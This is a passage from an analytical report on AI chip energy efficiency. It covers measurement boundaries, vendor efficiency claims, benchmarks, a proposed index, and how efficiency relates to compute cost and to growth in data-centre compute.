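Operators can partly overcome this limit by serving many users at once, because the chip then reads each parameter once for all of them. In the example, arithmetic would take as long as reading the parameters at about 281 simultaneous users on the B200, compared with about 26 on the P100 if the model had fit in its memory. But large batches make each user wait longer, and the chip still has to read a separate record of each user's conversation, known as the KV cache. Long conversations can therefore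 remain limited by memory even in a large batch.

Smaller formats also help in decode, because they reduce the bytes read per token. A model that shrinks 3.5-fold in NVFP4 could generate up to 3.5 times as many tokens per joule from the same memory. This gain is real, but it is limited by the same floor as before.

FLOP per joule is therefore the better guide for training and prefill, and bytes per joule for decode. New memory can still make bytes per joule jump. OpenAI's Jalapeño chip uses HBM4, the newest generation, and reads 15.4 × 10¹² bytes per second at a rated 700 watts. That is 3.3 times the bandwidth per watt of the GB200's chips.

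### Which watts?

Efficiency is usually calculated by dividing peak speed by TDP, which gives a figure that NVIDIA's chips can't sustain. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the company calculates peak speeds at the "boost" clock, which a chip can hold only for a limited time before it exceeds its TDP and has to slow down. They also cite a textbook estimate that TDP is about two-thirds of a chip's maximum power draw.

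A chip can also use less power than its rating. OpenAI rates Jalapeño at 700 watts but measured no more than 550 in sustained use on the models it tested. The rating is also partly a choice. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, puts NVIDIA's Rubin chip at 900 to 1,150 watts per computing die, depending on the configuration. If NVIDIA quotes the same peak speed for both power ratings, the chip looks 28% more efficient at the lower one.

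The equipment around the chip also draws power. Shan and colleagues describe a Jalapeño rack that holds 128 chips and draws 130 kilowatts, next to a rack of ordinary processors that draws 31 kilowatts in production. The table divides this power among the 128 chips. Its last row assumes the power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.25 that NVIDIA gives for Blackwell systems.

| What the power figure covers | Watts per chip |
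|---|---|
| The chip, highest sustained measurement | 550 |
| The chip, TDP | 700 |
| The rack, including its network switches | 1,020 |
| The rack and its host computers | 1,260 |
| The facility, at a PUE of 1.25 | 1,570 |

The same hardware is 2.9 times as efficient when measured at the first boundary as at the last. A series that began with rated chips and ended with metered facilities would understate progress by about 2.4 years at 40% a year, and the reverse switch would overstate it by the same amount.

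When the whole facility's power is counted, better buildings can add a little to the trend. NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* gives a PUE of 1.1 for Rubin systems, which would raise facility efficiency by 14% over Blackwell. Since PUE can't fall below 1, further improvements to it could add at most another 10%.

The same article says that up to 40% of a very large site's power can be lost before it reaches the computing equipment, whereas a PUE of 1.25 corresponds to a loss of only 20%. NVIDIA's larger figure probably includes both cooling and capacity that operators reserve but never use. If so, its denominator is the power a site has contracted for, and operators could improve the ratio by installing more chips.

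### What chipmakers claim

NVIDIA claims much faster efficiency gains when output is counted in tokens instead of FLOP. In *NVIDIA Blackwell architecture for AI factory*, Wright (2024) shows the energy needed to generate one token with a 1.8-trillion-parameter model falling from 17,000 joules on Pascal to 1,200 on Volta, 150 on Ampere, 10 on Hopper and 0.4 on Blackwell. That is a 42,500-fold gain, which NVIDIA rounds up to 45,000. The same slides show a 1,000-fold increase in speed.

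Much of the difference comes from the choice of model. In FP16, 1.8 trillion parameters take up 3.6 trillion bytes. A P100 has 16 billion bytes of memory, so it would take 225 of them just to hold the model, and they would spend much of their time and energy passing data to one another. The Next Platform (2024), reporting on Huang's keynote, took the 17,000 joules as a sign that nobody could have run such a model usefully in 2016. The comparison is a fair statement about what became possible, but it is close to useless as an efficiency trend because it starts from a job that nobody would have run on the older chip.

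By 2026, NVIDIA's claim had grown again, to a million-fold rise in inference throughput per megawatt over six generations. If those generations run from Pascal in 2016 to Rubin in 2026, throughput per megawatt has doubled every six months. The article's text doesn't name the model or number format behind the figure.

Multiplying NVIDIA's separate claims gives 850,000, which is close to that figure. NVIDIA claims a 1,700-fold drop in energy per token from Pascal to Hopper, up to 50-fold more throughput per megawatt from Hopper to Blackwell Ultra, and up to 10-fold more from Blackwell to Rubin. NVIDIA may have calculated its figure differently, but this calculation combines three different models and two best cases. By comparison, the Green500 record for measured 64-bit efficiency rose only 16-fold from 2013 to 2026.

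**AMD's goal is more modest and easier to follow.** AMD wants to raise the energy efficiency of a rack, for both training and inference, 20-fold between 2024 and 2030, or 65% a year. It estimates that it had reached 4-fold by mid-2026, ahead of its 3-fold target and more than double the historical trend. That trend is evidently close to Epoch AI's 40% a year, which would give 1.96-fold in two years. To reach 20-fold by 2030, AMD now needs gains of 50% a year.

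AMD says the 4-fold figure combines measurements with modelled estimates for products whose final performance it didn't yet have. The goal refers to "representative" racks and includes projected improvements in memory and networking as well as arithmetic. A forecaster can use the goal as evidence of what AMD's engineers consider feasible, but not yet as an observation for estimating the trend.

Performance per rack is also a very poor stand-in for performance per watt. AMD expects two of its racks in 2030 to match the computing power of 570 racks from 2024 while using a twentieth of the electricity. Each new rack would then do 285 times as much work as an old one but draw about 14 times as much power.

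OpenAI reports that its Jalapeño chip does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as NVIDIA's GB200 or GB300 (the Blackwell Ultra successor to the GB200) on the same models, when each system runs at its highest throughput. OpenAI used each chip's published power rating for this comparison, although the 550 watts it measured for Jalapeño would have given its chip a larger advantage. However, chip ratings leave out the switches and host computers, which make up over 40% of the power per chip in the Jalapeño system.

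Changing the denominator from watts to chip packages reverses some of the rankings. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* reports that the GB300 still leads by 20% to 25% per package. OpenAI's own numbers imply a lead of 20% on the DeepSeek R1 model and 30% on Kimi K2.5.

The required speed of response matters far more. On DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño's advantage per kilowatt over the GB300 is 1.7-fold when each system runs at its highest throughput, but 104-fold at 169 tokens per second for each user, the GB300's top speed. Near that speed, the GB300 serves so few users at a time that it wastes most of its power.

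### What independent tests confirm

OpenAI ran its comparison on InferenceX, a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis that measures how fast a system serves real language models. Shan and colleagues watched the runs in OpenAI's laboratory and checked that the chip answered a set of mathematics problems as accurately as NVIDIA's chips did. They are enthusiastic but list some large caveats. OpenAI supplied all the numbers. The tests covered only single requests with about 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, which are easier to tune for than AI agents' long, many-step sessions. And Jalapeño will compete with Rubin, which also uses HBM4, so the comparison with Blackwell overstates its advantage.

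Shan and colleagues also compared Jalapeño with Rubin results that NVIDIA and the cloud company CoreWeave published in July 2026. Jalapeño still came out ahead per megawatt, but both chips were at an early stage and neither set of results came from an independent tester.

SemiAnalysis puts Rubin at 5.4 times the GB200's performance per megawatt, while NVIDIA claims up to 10 times over Blackwell. The lower figure neither confirms nor refutes NVIDIA's claim, because the two may not describe the same workload and "up to" denotes the best case. Still, the gap suggests that a forecaster should discount such claims by about half. Even a 5.4-fold gain is well above the usual gain in FP16 performance per rated watt from one generation to the next, which has been between 1.6- and 1.9-fold since the V100, so tokens per joule are improving faster than FLOP per joule.

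Measured performance depends partly on software. OpenAI's engineers more than doubled Jalapeño's throughput at some response speeds in less than two weeks through software changes alone. To allow for this, SemiAnalysis compared Rubin with the GB200's results from 2025, when the GB200's software was at a similar stage. Rubin's advantage would presumably be smaller against a GB200 running current software.

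InferenceX is good evidence about throughput but weaker evidence about energy. OpenAI's version of the results divides throughput by rated chip power. SemiAnalysis divides it by "all-in" power drawn from the utility, which is a better boundary for counting energy use. Ideally, though, a benchmark of energy efficiency should include a meter reading from the system under test.

MLPerf Power, from the industry consortium MLCommons, comes closer to this ideal. Participants use a power meter to measure the whole system while it runs a prescribed task. But NVIDIA and OpenAI cite InferenceX for their comparisons on DeepSeek R1, and AMD uses its own method for the 20-fold goal. None of them supports these claims with an MLPerf Power result.

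### Is density harder to inflate?

The trend in transistor density depends much less on what is counted, because density is based on a physical count. TechPowerUp lists the P100 with 15.3 billion transistors on 610 square millimetres, or 25 million per square millimetre. The B200 has 130 million per square millimetre, 5.2 times as many.

Transistors per package rose 13.6-fold because the B200 has two large dies, so using that count instead of density would exaggerate the gain by a factor of 2.6. For efficiency, NVIDIA's 42,500-fold gain in energy per token is about 1,500 times the gain in FP16 per rated watt.

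Transistor density is hard to inflate because it leaves out nearly everything a buyer cares about, but it is still a useful check on efficiency claims. If a company reports a 25-fold gain in efficiency while density rises by a third, most of the gain must have come from number formats, design, software or a change in the task being measured. Forecasters can then ask which of those could happen again.

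### A specification for a usable index

US export rules contain a partial remedy for the format problem. As Del Sozzo and colleagues explain, regulators score a chip by multiplying its dense speed, in units of 10¹² FLOP/s, by the number of bits in the format. The 1,000-watt B200 scores 36,000 in FP16, FP8 and FP4. But the rules use a chip's highest score across formats. The B300 has extra FP4 hardware, so it scores 56,000 even though its FP16 speed is the same as the B200's. Comparing chips in a single format is therefore safer than adjusting for the number of bits.

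Training and decode need separate indices because arithmetic limits one and memory usually limits the other. A usable pair might look like this.

| | Training index | Decode index |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | FLOP per joule | Output tokens per joule |
| Number format | FP16, dense | 8-bit, dense |
| Workload | A set number of training steps on a named open model | A named open model, 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, at 50 tokens per second per user |
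| What counts as work | Operations the model needs, at the speed reached | Tokens from answers that pass a fixed accuracy test |
| Power | Metered average over the whole run | Metered average over the whole run |
| Boundary | Racks, switches and host computers, with PUE reported separately | The same |

The particular values matter less than keeping them fixed. Someone who prefers 4-bit decode can start a second series, but shouldn't join it to the first. Each result also needs a software version and a date, so later readers can separate software improvements from chip improvements.

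The named model will cause the most trouble, because popular models go out of date within a year or two, and old chips often can't run the new ones sensibly. Economists have the same problem when they track prices while the goods on sale change, and they deal with it by linking short comparisons. Testers could run both the outgoing and the incoming model on each new chip and its predecessor, take the geometric mean of the two efficiency gains, and multiply these means together over the years. If a new chip were 2 times as efficient on the old model and 4.5 times as efficient on the new one, the index would record a threefold gain. Testers would have to choose both models before seeing the results, and use only models that people actually ran on the older chip.

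## Can efficiency predict what compute will cost?

Energy efficiency is a weak guide to the cost of compute, because AI companies spend about twice as much on hardware as on everything that scales with power. In a data centre full of NVIDIA's GB200 chips, doubling FLOP per joule at an unchanged hardware price would cut the cost of a delivered FLOP by about 16%, while doubling performance per dollar would cut it by 34%. Efficiency could become a better guide over the next few years, but only if hardware gets cheaper faster than it gets more efficient, and the published trends conflict on this point.

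### The cost of one delivered FLOP

The owner of a data centre buys chips, servers and network equipment, and has to recover their price over a working life of a few years. The owner also pays for electricity and for the building, cooling and grid connection, which engineers size according to the power they must handle. Adding the two parts gives

cost per FLOP = (r/D + k/E) / (u × T)

D is performance per dollar, measured in peak FLOP/s per dollar of hardware, and r is the fraction of the hardware price that the owner must recover each year. E is efficiency in peak FLOP per joule, and k is the yearly cost of supplying one watt. Dividing by the utilisation, u, and the number of seconds in a year, T (3.15 × 10⁷), converts the yearly cost per unit of peak speed into a cost per delivered operation. Performance per dollar affects only the first term in the brackets, and efficiency only the second.

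The cost of a watt is itself a sum:

k = (8.76 × electricity price × PUE × load) + (facility cost per watt × yearly charge) + other running costs

One watt drawn all year uses 8.76 kilowatt-hours, and the load is the average share of the site's computing power capacity in use. The cost of the building is included in k because each rack can supply only a limited amount of power. *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025) points out that infrastructure cost per chip thus depends on how many servers fit in a rack, and that in most data centres the rack and its equipment cost more than the electricity. An efficient chip therefore saves its owner more on construction than on electricity.

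Epoch AI has modelled a typical American data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment, all in GB200 racks. It assumes electricity at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, a PUE of 1.14 and a load of 71%. The yearly capital charge, which includes the return investors expect, is 24% of the price of the servers and networking and 13% of the price of the facility. The total is $8.5 billion a year, or $8.50 per watt. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives the up-front cost as $38 billion and the yearly operating cost as $0.9 billion.

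We can use these figures to separate the cost of the hardware from the cost of the facility. If the hardware costs x billion dollars, then 0.24x + 0.13(38 − x) = 7.6, so the hardware costs about $24 billion and the facility about $14 billion.

Converting watts into a number of chips requires the power of a GB200 plus its share of the server and network. SemiAnalysis' all-in figure for the B200 implies about 1.5 watts of computing equipment per watt of the chip's rated power. At that ratio, the 1,200-watt GB200 would need about 1,800 watts.

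| Yearly cost | Per watt of computing equipment | Per GB200 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and network | $5.80 | $10,400 | 68% |
| Building, cooling, grid connection | $1.80 | $3,200 | 21% |
| Electricity | $0.59 | $1,100 | 7% |
| Maintenance, staff, taxes and other | $0.31 | $600 | 4% |
| Total | $8.50 | $15,300 | 100% |

The last three costs make up 32% of the total. Counting all maintenance and taxes as power costs slightly overstates the share that efficiency affects, since some maintenance and taxes depend on the hardware.

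A GB200 has a peak FP16 speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, it delivers about 3.2 × 10²² FLOP a year, so 10¹⁸ FLOP cost about 49 cents. A training run of 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $107 million. The figure of 1,800 watts may be too low, because Epoch AI estimates that GPUs draw only about 40% of the power in frontier AI data centres. At that share, 10¹⁸ FLOP would cost 71 cents, but the percentages in the table would stay the same.

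Other estimates give a similar split. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. With the same yearly charges and operating costs, 27% of the total scales with power. CRA, a consulting firm whose clients include utilities, puts a large data centre at about $12 million per megawatt in *EFLOPS MWs The economics behind data center growth* (2025), close to the $14 million derived above. CRA notes that people in the energy business tend to treat power as a key cost, when it may be a relatively small one.

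The chairman of Foxconn, which assembles servers for NVIDIA, expects a gigawatt data center using next-generation Vera Rubin hardware to need 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. He puts total capital at $47 billion and electricity at $1.3 billion a year. Under Epoch's yearly charges, 29% of that cost scales with power. The electricity bill is more than double Epoch's, but the racks are also more expensive.

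### When does efficiency matter most?

The next table varies electricity price and hardware lifetime, the two assumptions most likely to strengthen the case for efficiency. The high electricity price is the Swiss price of 125.2 euros per megawatt-hour quoted in *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures*, or about 14.5 cents per kilowatt-hour at an assumed $1.16 to the euro. For hardware lifetime, the table uses Epoch's totals of about $7 billion a year if the hardware lasts seven years and $13 billion if it lasts three.

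| Case | Hardware, per watt per year | Power-related, per watt per year | Share that scales with power | Saving if efficiency doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's model | $5.80 | $2.70 | 32% | 16% |
| Swiss electricity | $5.80 | $3.14 | 35% | 18% |
| Seven-year hardware life | $4.30 | $2.70 | 39% | 19% |
| Both | $4.30 | $3.14 | 42% | 21% |
| Three-year hardware life | $10.30 | $2.70 | 21% | 10% |

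Dear electricity makes surprisingly little difference. The price would have to reach about 52 cents per kilowatt-hour before the power-related costs equalled the cost of the hardware. A comparison of the United States and the United Arab Emirates points the same way. In GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, provisional estimates for a 100-megawatt site come out about equal in the two countries, although energy is cheaper in the US. (American construction costs are higher, which offsets some of the advantage.)

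The life of the hardware matters more, and efficiency matters most once the hardware is paid for. The owner of an old chip can ignore its purchase price and compare only the cost of powering it with the full cost of a replacement. On Epoch's figures, the old chip is worth keeping if it is at least 32% as efficient as the new one, the same 32% as in the table. A GB200 performs 2.1 × 10¹² FLOP per rated joule, so the threshold is about 6.6 × 10¹¹. An A100, at 7.8 × 10¹¹, would be worth keeping, but a V100, at 4.2 × 10¹¹, would be worth replacing even if it had no resale value.

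That calculation assumes the old chips take up space and power the new ones could use. If the space would otherwise be empty, only the running costs of $0.90 per watt count, so the threshold drops to about 2.2 × 10¹¹ and the V100 is worth running too. Efficiency is therefore useful for predicting when companies will retire chips, though it is a poor predictor of what new compute costs.

### What links efficiency to performance per dollar?

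Efficiency could still predict the larger, hardware part of the cost if the two trends moved together. They are related by an identity:

performance per dollar = FLOP per joule × (watts per dollar of hardware)

If a chip's price per watt stays constant, performance per dollar grows at the same rate as efficiency. A forecaster who predicts cost from the efficiency trend alone is implicitly assuming a constant price per watt.

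In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data on NVIDIA's data-centre chips, release prices rose 14.8% a year from 2007 to 2025 while rated power rose 4.6%, so the price per watt rose about 10% a year. FP16 performance per dollar therefore grew more slowly than performance per watt, at 40.8% a year against about 55%. A forecast that assumed the two would grow at the same rate would have put performance per dollar at 1.6 times the actual figure after five years. Among the top chips of each year, prices rose 22.7% a year and the price per rated watt rose 13% a year, which compounds to about ninefold over 18 years.

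In more recent chips, by contrast, performance per dollar has improved faster than performance per watt. Epoch AI's estimates of what buyers paid imply a price of about $37,000 for a GB200 in late 2025, compared with $26,000 for an H100. Per rated watt, that is $31 for the GB200 and $37 for the H100. The GB200 delivers 1.76 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, but only 1.5 times as much per watt.

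The price per watt has therefore risen in one dataset, stayed roughly flat in Epoch's wider set of chips, and fallen in the latest generation. Nobody has found a rule for predicting it. It depends on NVIDIA's margin, the price of memory and demand for chips, none of which depends much on efficiency.

### How fast is performance per dollar growing?

The main estimates of growth, 41% and 49% a year, come from very different methods and are closer than they look.

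Del Sozzo and colleagues fit a line through the release prices of individual chips, giving each chip equal weight regardless of how many were sold. The price data is the weak point, because NVIDIA usually announces no official price for its best data-centre chips and large customers negotiate bulk deals. The researchers therefore describe the launch price as more of a theoretical notion than a published number. They left out 34 of their 102 chips because they couldn't find a launch price for them.

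Epoch weights each chip by sales. For every quarter since 2023, it divides the total performance of the chips sold by the total spending on them, in constant 2025 dollars. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that Epoch's older studies, which didn't weight by sales, found that performance per dollar grew only 30% a year. The new method measures what an average dollar buys, so its growth rate also depends on how fast buyers switch to newer chips. Chips bought in 2024 gave 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more than those bought in 2024. Epoch kept the 49% figure in its November 2026 summary of trends, although the data behind it end in 2025.

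Epoch's price estimates are also rough. Epoch assumes a constant price for every chip except the H100, so the estimates exclude later discounts on those chips. The H100's assumed price drops from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025.

Much of the remaining gap comes from how performance is measured. Epoch uses the score from the US export rules, which counts the GB300's extra FP4 hardware. The GB300 accounted for more than half of all spending in the last quarter of 2025, so this choice has a large effect on the result. Recalculating Epoch's series with the GB300 at its FP16 speed lowers growth from 49% to about 40% a year, almost exactly the MIT figure. Some of that agreement is luck, because the periods differ and the MIT prices aren't adjusted for inflation.

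Both trends include one-off gains like those that distort the efficiency record. Epoch calculates that the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and gives 37 times the performance per dollar. In FP16 alone, performance per dollar rose about 24-fold, or 43% a year over nine years. Tensor cores account for a factor of four, and without them growth was about 22% a year. A forecaster who extends a 40% trend to 2030 assumes that either more such jumps will come or ordinary improvements will keep getting cheaper.

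The widely used chart in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* shows a slower-moving version of the series. It measures 32-bit speed per inflation-adjusted dollar of purchase price. The chart suits comparisons with older chips, but most AI training uses shorter number formats. It also covers only the hardware term of the cost formula, leaving out electricity, cooling and buildings.

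### Will efficiency matter more or less in future?

The power-related share of cost rises if hardware gets cheaper per FLOP/s faster than it gets more efficient, and falls if efficiency improves faster. The next table starts from Epoch's 32% share and applies two pairs of growth rates for five years, holding the yearly cost of a watt constant.

| Growth rates assumed | Performance per dollar | FLOP per joule | Power-related share after five years |
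|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, all NVIDIA data-centre chips, 2007–2025 | 40.8% | 55% | 22% |
| Epoch per dollar since 2023, with efficiency at its pace since 2017 | 49% | 25% | 53% |

Del Sozzo and colleagues suggest that hardware purchases increasingly dominate the lifetime cost of compute, though they say this still needs to be confirmed. In Epoch's model, hardware does dominate now. It is more doubtful that its share is growing, because that depends on an efficiency trend that includes the 2017 jump. If efficiency grew 25% a year, even 40% growth in performance per dollar would raise the power-related share to about 45% in five years.

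Efficiency also sets a ceiling on how cheap compute can get, however far hardware prices fall. The ceiling is

FLOP per dollar ≤ (FLOP per joule) × (joules per dollar)

In Epoch's model, electricity is 7% of the cost. If everything else, including the chips and the building, were free, compute would be about 14 times cheaper, and further progress would have to come from efficiency or cheaper power. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, bases its long-run limit on electricity cost alone. It starts from an H100 at $40,000, which gives about 10¹⁸ FLOP a year per dollar, and caps this figure at 10²³. The limit combines an estimate of the best efficiency that today's type of transistor could reach with 3.6 × 10⁸ joules per dollar, or one cent per kilowatt-hour. At Epoch's electricity price, a dollar buys about an eighth as much energy.

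The model therefore uses performance per dollar for the near term and efficiency for the long-run limit. This division seems sensible, although *GATE* notes that it may not be possible to get the best efficiency and the cheapest energy at the same time.

### Does transistor density do any better?

Density was a good guide to cost until about 2011, when the cost per transistor stopped falling, according to Asterisk. Evidence about recent processes is limited because chip factories negotiate prices privately.

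The current manufacturing cost per transistor can at least be estimated. In *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, the brokerage Bernstein estimates that the companies that manufacture the GB200's silicon receive about $1.1 billion per gigawatt of data centre, or 2.5% to 3% of the capital cost. At 1,800 watts per chip, a gigawatt powers about 556,000 chips, so the manufacturers receive about $2,000 per chip. Each chip has 208 billion transistors, which works out to roughly one cent per million transistors. A single estimate can't show whether this cost is rising or falling, and the figure may include some packaging.

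Cheaper transistors would save little in Epoch's model. If density doubled and a square millimetre of silicon cost the same as before, the factory's $1.1 billion would fall by half, reducing the yearly cost by about 1.6%. If NVIDIA instead kept its margin at 80% and lowered its price in proportion, the reduction would be about 8%. Even then, doubling density would reduce the cost only half as much as doubling efficiency.

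This counts only the price of silicon. A denser chip can also be faster and use less power, which would show up in D and E, but density no longer predicts those gains reliably.

Density also includes transistors that buyers can't use. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the full design of NVIDIA's Hopper chip has 18,432 general-purpose 32-bit cores, while the products sold have 16,896 or 14,592. The spare cores let NVIDIA sell chips with manufacturing defects, which lowers the cost of a working chip without changing its density.

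Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory accounts for 63% of an AI chip's component costs, up from 52% in early 2024, and Del Sozzo and colleagues describe a shortage that is pushing memory prices up. A forecaster could not have predicted this from either logic density or FLOP per joule.

### Do buyers pay more for efficient chips?

Supporters of efficiency reply that a company unable to get more electricity should be willing to pay extra for a chip that does more computation per watt. The hardware price would then partly reflect efficiency, so the two terms of the formula would no longer be separate.

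The size of the premium depends on how scarce power is. Suppose a new chip matched the GB200's speed but needed 900 watts of computing equipment instead of 1,800. At $2.70 per watt per year, it would save its owner about $2,400 a year. Dividing that by the yearly charge of 0.24 gives a justified premium of about $10,000, or 23% of the hardware price. If the site had no other way to expand, and the owner could therefore also earn an assumed $5 a year in profit from each spare watt, the premium would rise to about $29,000.

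The reasoning is sound, but the available prices offer little support for it. In late 2025 the GB200 was more efficient than the H100 and also 43% cheaper per unit of FP16 speed. The comparison is imperfect because the GB200 is newer, and the H100's price should have fallen to compensate for its lower efficiency. It fell by only 13% over two years, and buyers mostly stopped buying it instead. By the last quarter of 2025, the H100 and H200 together made up 1% of the spending that Epoch tracked.

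The long rise in NVIDIA's prices fits the reply somewhat better, since buyers have paid more per watt as chips have done more work per watt. But if scarce power were driving prices, we would expect them to have risen faster once AI companies began to run short of it. A steady exponential trend accounts for 97% of the variation in the top chips' release prices since 2007, which leaves room for only a modest acceleration. Higher margins, larger chips and more expensive memory would produce the same rise.

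Rental prices don't settle the question either. *When we pay for AI cloud compute, what are we really paying* finds a strong correlation between a GPU's launch price and what cloud companies charge per hour for it. This would be expected if hardware makes up most of the cost, whether or not the launch price includes a premium for efficiency. A better test would compare prices for chips of similar age and speed, sold in the same quarter to the same kind of buyer, at sites with plentiful power and sites with scarce power.

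Even if the premium exists, it is a weak reason to use efficiency to forecast cost. If a buyer pays an extra $10,000 for a chip that saves $10,000 worth of power, the chipmaker captures the whole gain. Efficiency would predict the chip's value, but the buyer's cost per FLOP would not change.

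## Can efficiency predict how much compute can be built?

Energy efficiency predicts how much computing a site can do if its power supply is fixed. But AI companies have been adding power quickly. On four measures, extra power accounts for roughly 70–80% of the recent growth in compute, and efficiency for the rest. In 2025 the supply of chips seems to have been a tighter limit than electricity, because manufacturers couldn't produce enough packaging and memory.

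### One gigawatt, two generations of chips

The case for efficiency is strongest at a single site with a fixed grid connection. The computing it delivers is

FLOP/s = (P / PUE) × s × E × u

P is the power the site receives, and dividing it by the PUE removes the power used for cooling and lost in power conversion. The AI chips use a share s of what remains, and network switches and ordinary processors use the rest. As in the cost formula, E is the chips' peak FLOP per joule and u is their utilisation.

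At the PUE of 1.14 in Epoch AI's cost model, one gigawatt of facility power leaves 877 megawatts for computing equipment. SemiAnalysis' all-in power figure for the B200 implies that the AI chips get about 67% of that, or 588 megawatts. The table compares using all of this power for H100s with using it all for B200s, at the 40% utilisation that Pilz and colleagues assume for large training runs.

| | H100 | B200 |
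|---|---|---|
| Rated power per chip | 700 W | 1,000 W |
| Power per chip, with its share of networking and cooling | 1,190 W | 1,700 W |
| Chips in one gigawatt | 840,000 | 590,000 |
| Peak FP16 speed (FLOP/s) | 8.3 × 10²⁰ | 13.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Delivered speed (FLOP/s) | 3.3 × 10²⁰ | 5.3 × 10²⁰ |

The site does 59% more computing with B200s, which is exactly the gain in FLOP per joule.

Operators can also increase the share of power that reaches the chips and the chips' utilisation, but neither can exceed 100%. Raising both to 100% would increase the output in this example about fourfold (1.7 × 2.5 = 4.25). After that, only more efficient chips could get more computing from the same gigawatt.

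Real sites deliver somewhat less compute per gigawatt than the table suggests. Epoch AI measures them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match a site's total speed. The Colossus system's 200,000 chips and 300 megawatts work out to about 670,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt. Epoch puts Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, at about 700,000 on 1.1 gigawatts. It projected about 1.0 million for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, by November 2026. If Abilene uses about one gigawatt then, it will deliver roughly 1.5 times as much compute per watt as Colossus, close to the gain in the table.

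### How much of the growth came from efficiency?

When power can grow too, compute grows by the product of the two growth factors. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln(growth in compute) = ln(growth in power) + ln(growth in efficiency)

Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, while their energy efficiency grew 1.34-fold a year. Efficiency therefore accounts for 32% of the performance growth on a log scale (ln 1.34 / ln 2.5 = 0.293 / 0.916). This share ranges from 24% to 39% across the confidence interval for efficiency growth.

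Power should account for the other 68%, but the paper's figure of 2.0-fold growth a year is slightly too high, since 2.0 × 1.34 is 2.68. Pilz and colleagues fitted each trend separately, so the figures need not multiply exactly. They also give a 13-month doubling time for power, which is 1.9-fold growth a year and fits almost perfectly.

The paper splits the growth equally between more chips and faster chips, each contributing a factor of 1.6 a year. The gain in speed per chip came from both better efficiency, which contributed a factor of 1.34, and higher power per chip, which contributed a factor of about 1.2.

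OpenAI's fleet provides a second test. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's electrical power for computing rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch estimates that its computing capacity rose from 103,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents over the same period. That is 17 times the compute on 9.5 times the power, so compute per watt rose about 1.8-fold, or 33% a year.

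This agrees closely with Pilz and colleagues, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. OpenAI's starting figure of 0.2 gigawatts is given to only one significant digit, so the true value could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25 gigawatts, and the gain in compute per watt anywhere from 1.3- to 2.2-fold. Epoch also used the power disclosures to estimate the number of H100-equivalents, so the compute and power series aren't independent.

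The split between power and efficiency is similar for the largest single site. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a list of its research, that site's computing capacity doubles every seven months and its power capacity every ten months. The ratio of these doubling times attributes 70% of the growth in computing capacity to power and the remaining 30% to efficiency.

Sales figures show that efficiency contributes unevenly from year to year. Epoch AI estimates how many of each chip NVIDIA sold each quarter, along with the chips' rated power. The next table adds these up for the third quarter of three successive years.

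| NVIDIA AI chips sold | Q3 2022 | Q3 2023 | Q3 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 74,000 | 343,000 | 832,000 |
| Rated power (megawatts) | 90 | 255 | 664 |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | 820 | 1,340 | 1,250 |

Efficiency accounted for about a third of the growth in the first year, when the H100 replaced the A100, and none in the second. In that second year, NVIDIA had no new generation to sell in volume, and part of its output was the H20, a chip it slowed down to comply with US export rules on sales to China. The total power draw of the chips sold still rose 2.6-fold.

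| What grew | Compute per year | Power per year | Efficiency per year | Efficiency's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 2.5× | 1.9× | 1.34× | 32% |
| Largest single site, since mid-2024 | 3.3× | 2.3× | 1.43× | 30% |
| OpenAI's fleet, 2023–2025 | 4.1× | 3.1× | 1.33× | 20% |
| NVIDIA's quarterly sales, 2022–2024 | 3.4× | 2.7× | 1.24× | 18% |

The efficiency column varies much less than the power column. A forecaster could have predicted efficiency fairly well and still been badly wrong about compute, because most of the uncertainty is in the amount of power that companies will add.

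Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing capacity of newly sold AI chips has doubled every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year. Growth was about 6-fold in 2023, when the H100 arrived. Epoch sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before NVIDIA's Rubin chips, which had not yet appeared in the company's reported sales.

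This 2.5-fold rate happens to match the rate for leading supercomputers, although it measures quarterly sales, not the size of the biggest systems. At that rate, annual additions of compute would be about 16 times as large after three years. Extrapolating only a 1.34-fold annual gain in efficiency would predict a 2.4-fold increase, too low by a factor of 6.5.

### Is electricity the limit?

Those who prefer efficiency can reply that the past is a poor guide because power was easy to get and soon won't be. CSIS goes further and claims that "power supply, not silicon, now sets the upper bound" on new AI compute. It cites slow grid connections, too few transmission lines, shortages of transformers and switchgear, and local opposition.

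These are real obstacles, but CSIS gives no waiting times for grid connections and no count of delayed projects. Its main numerical example is the supercomputer Aurora, which draws about 39 megawatts. This shows that large computers need a lot of electricity, but not that anyone has failed to get it.

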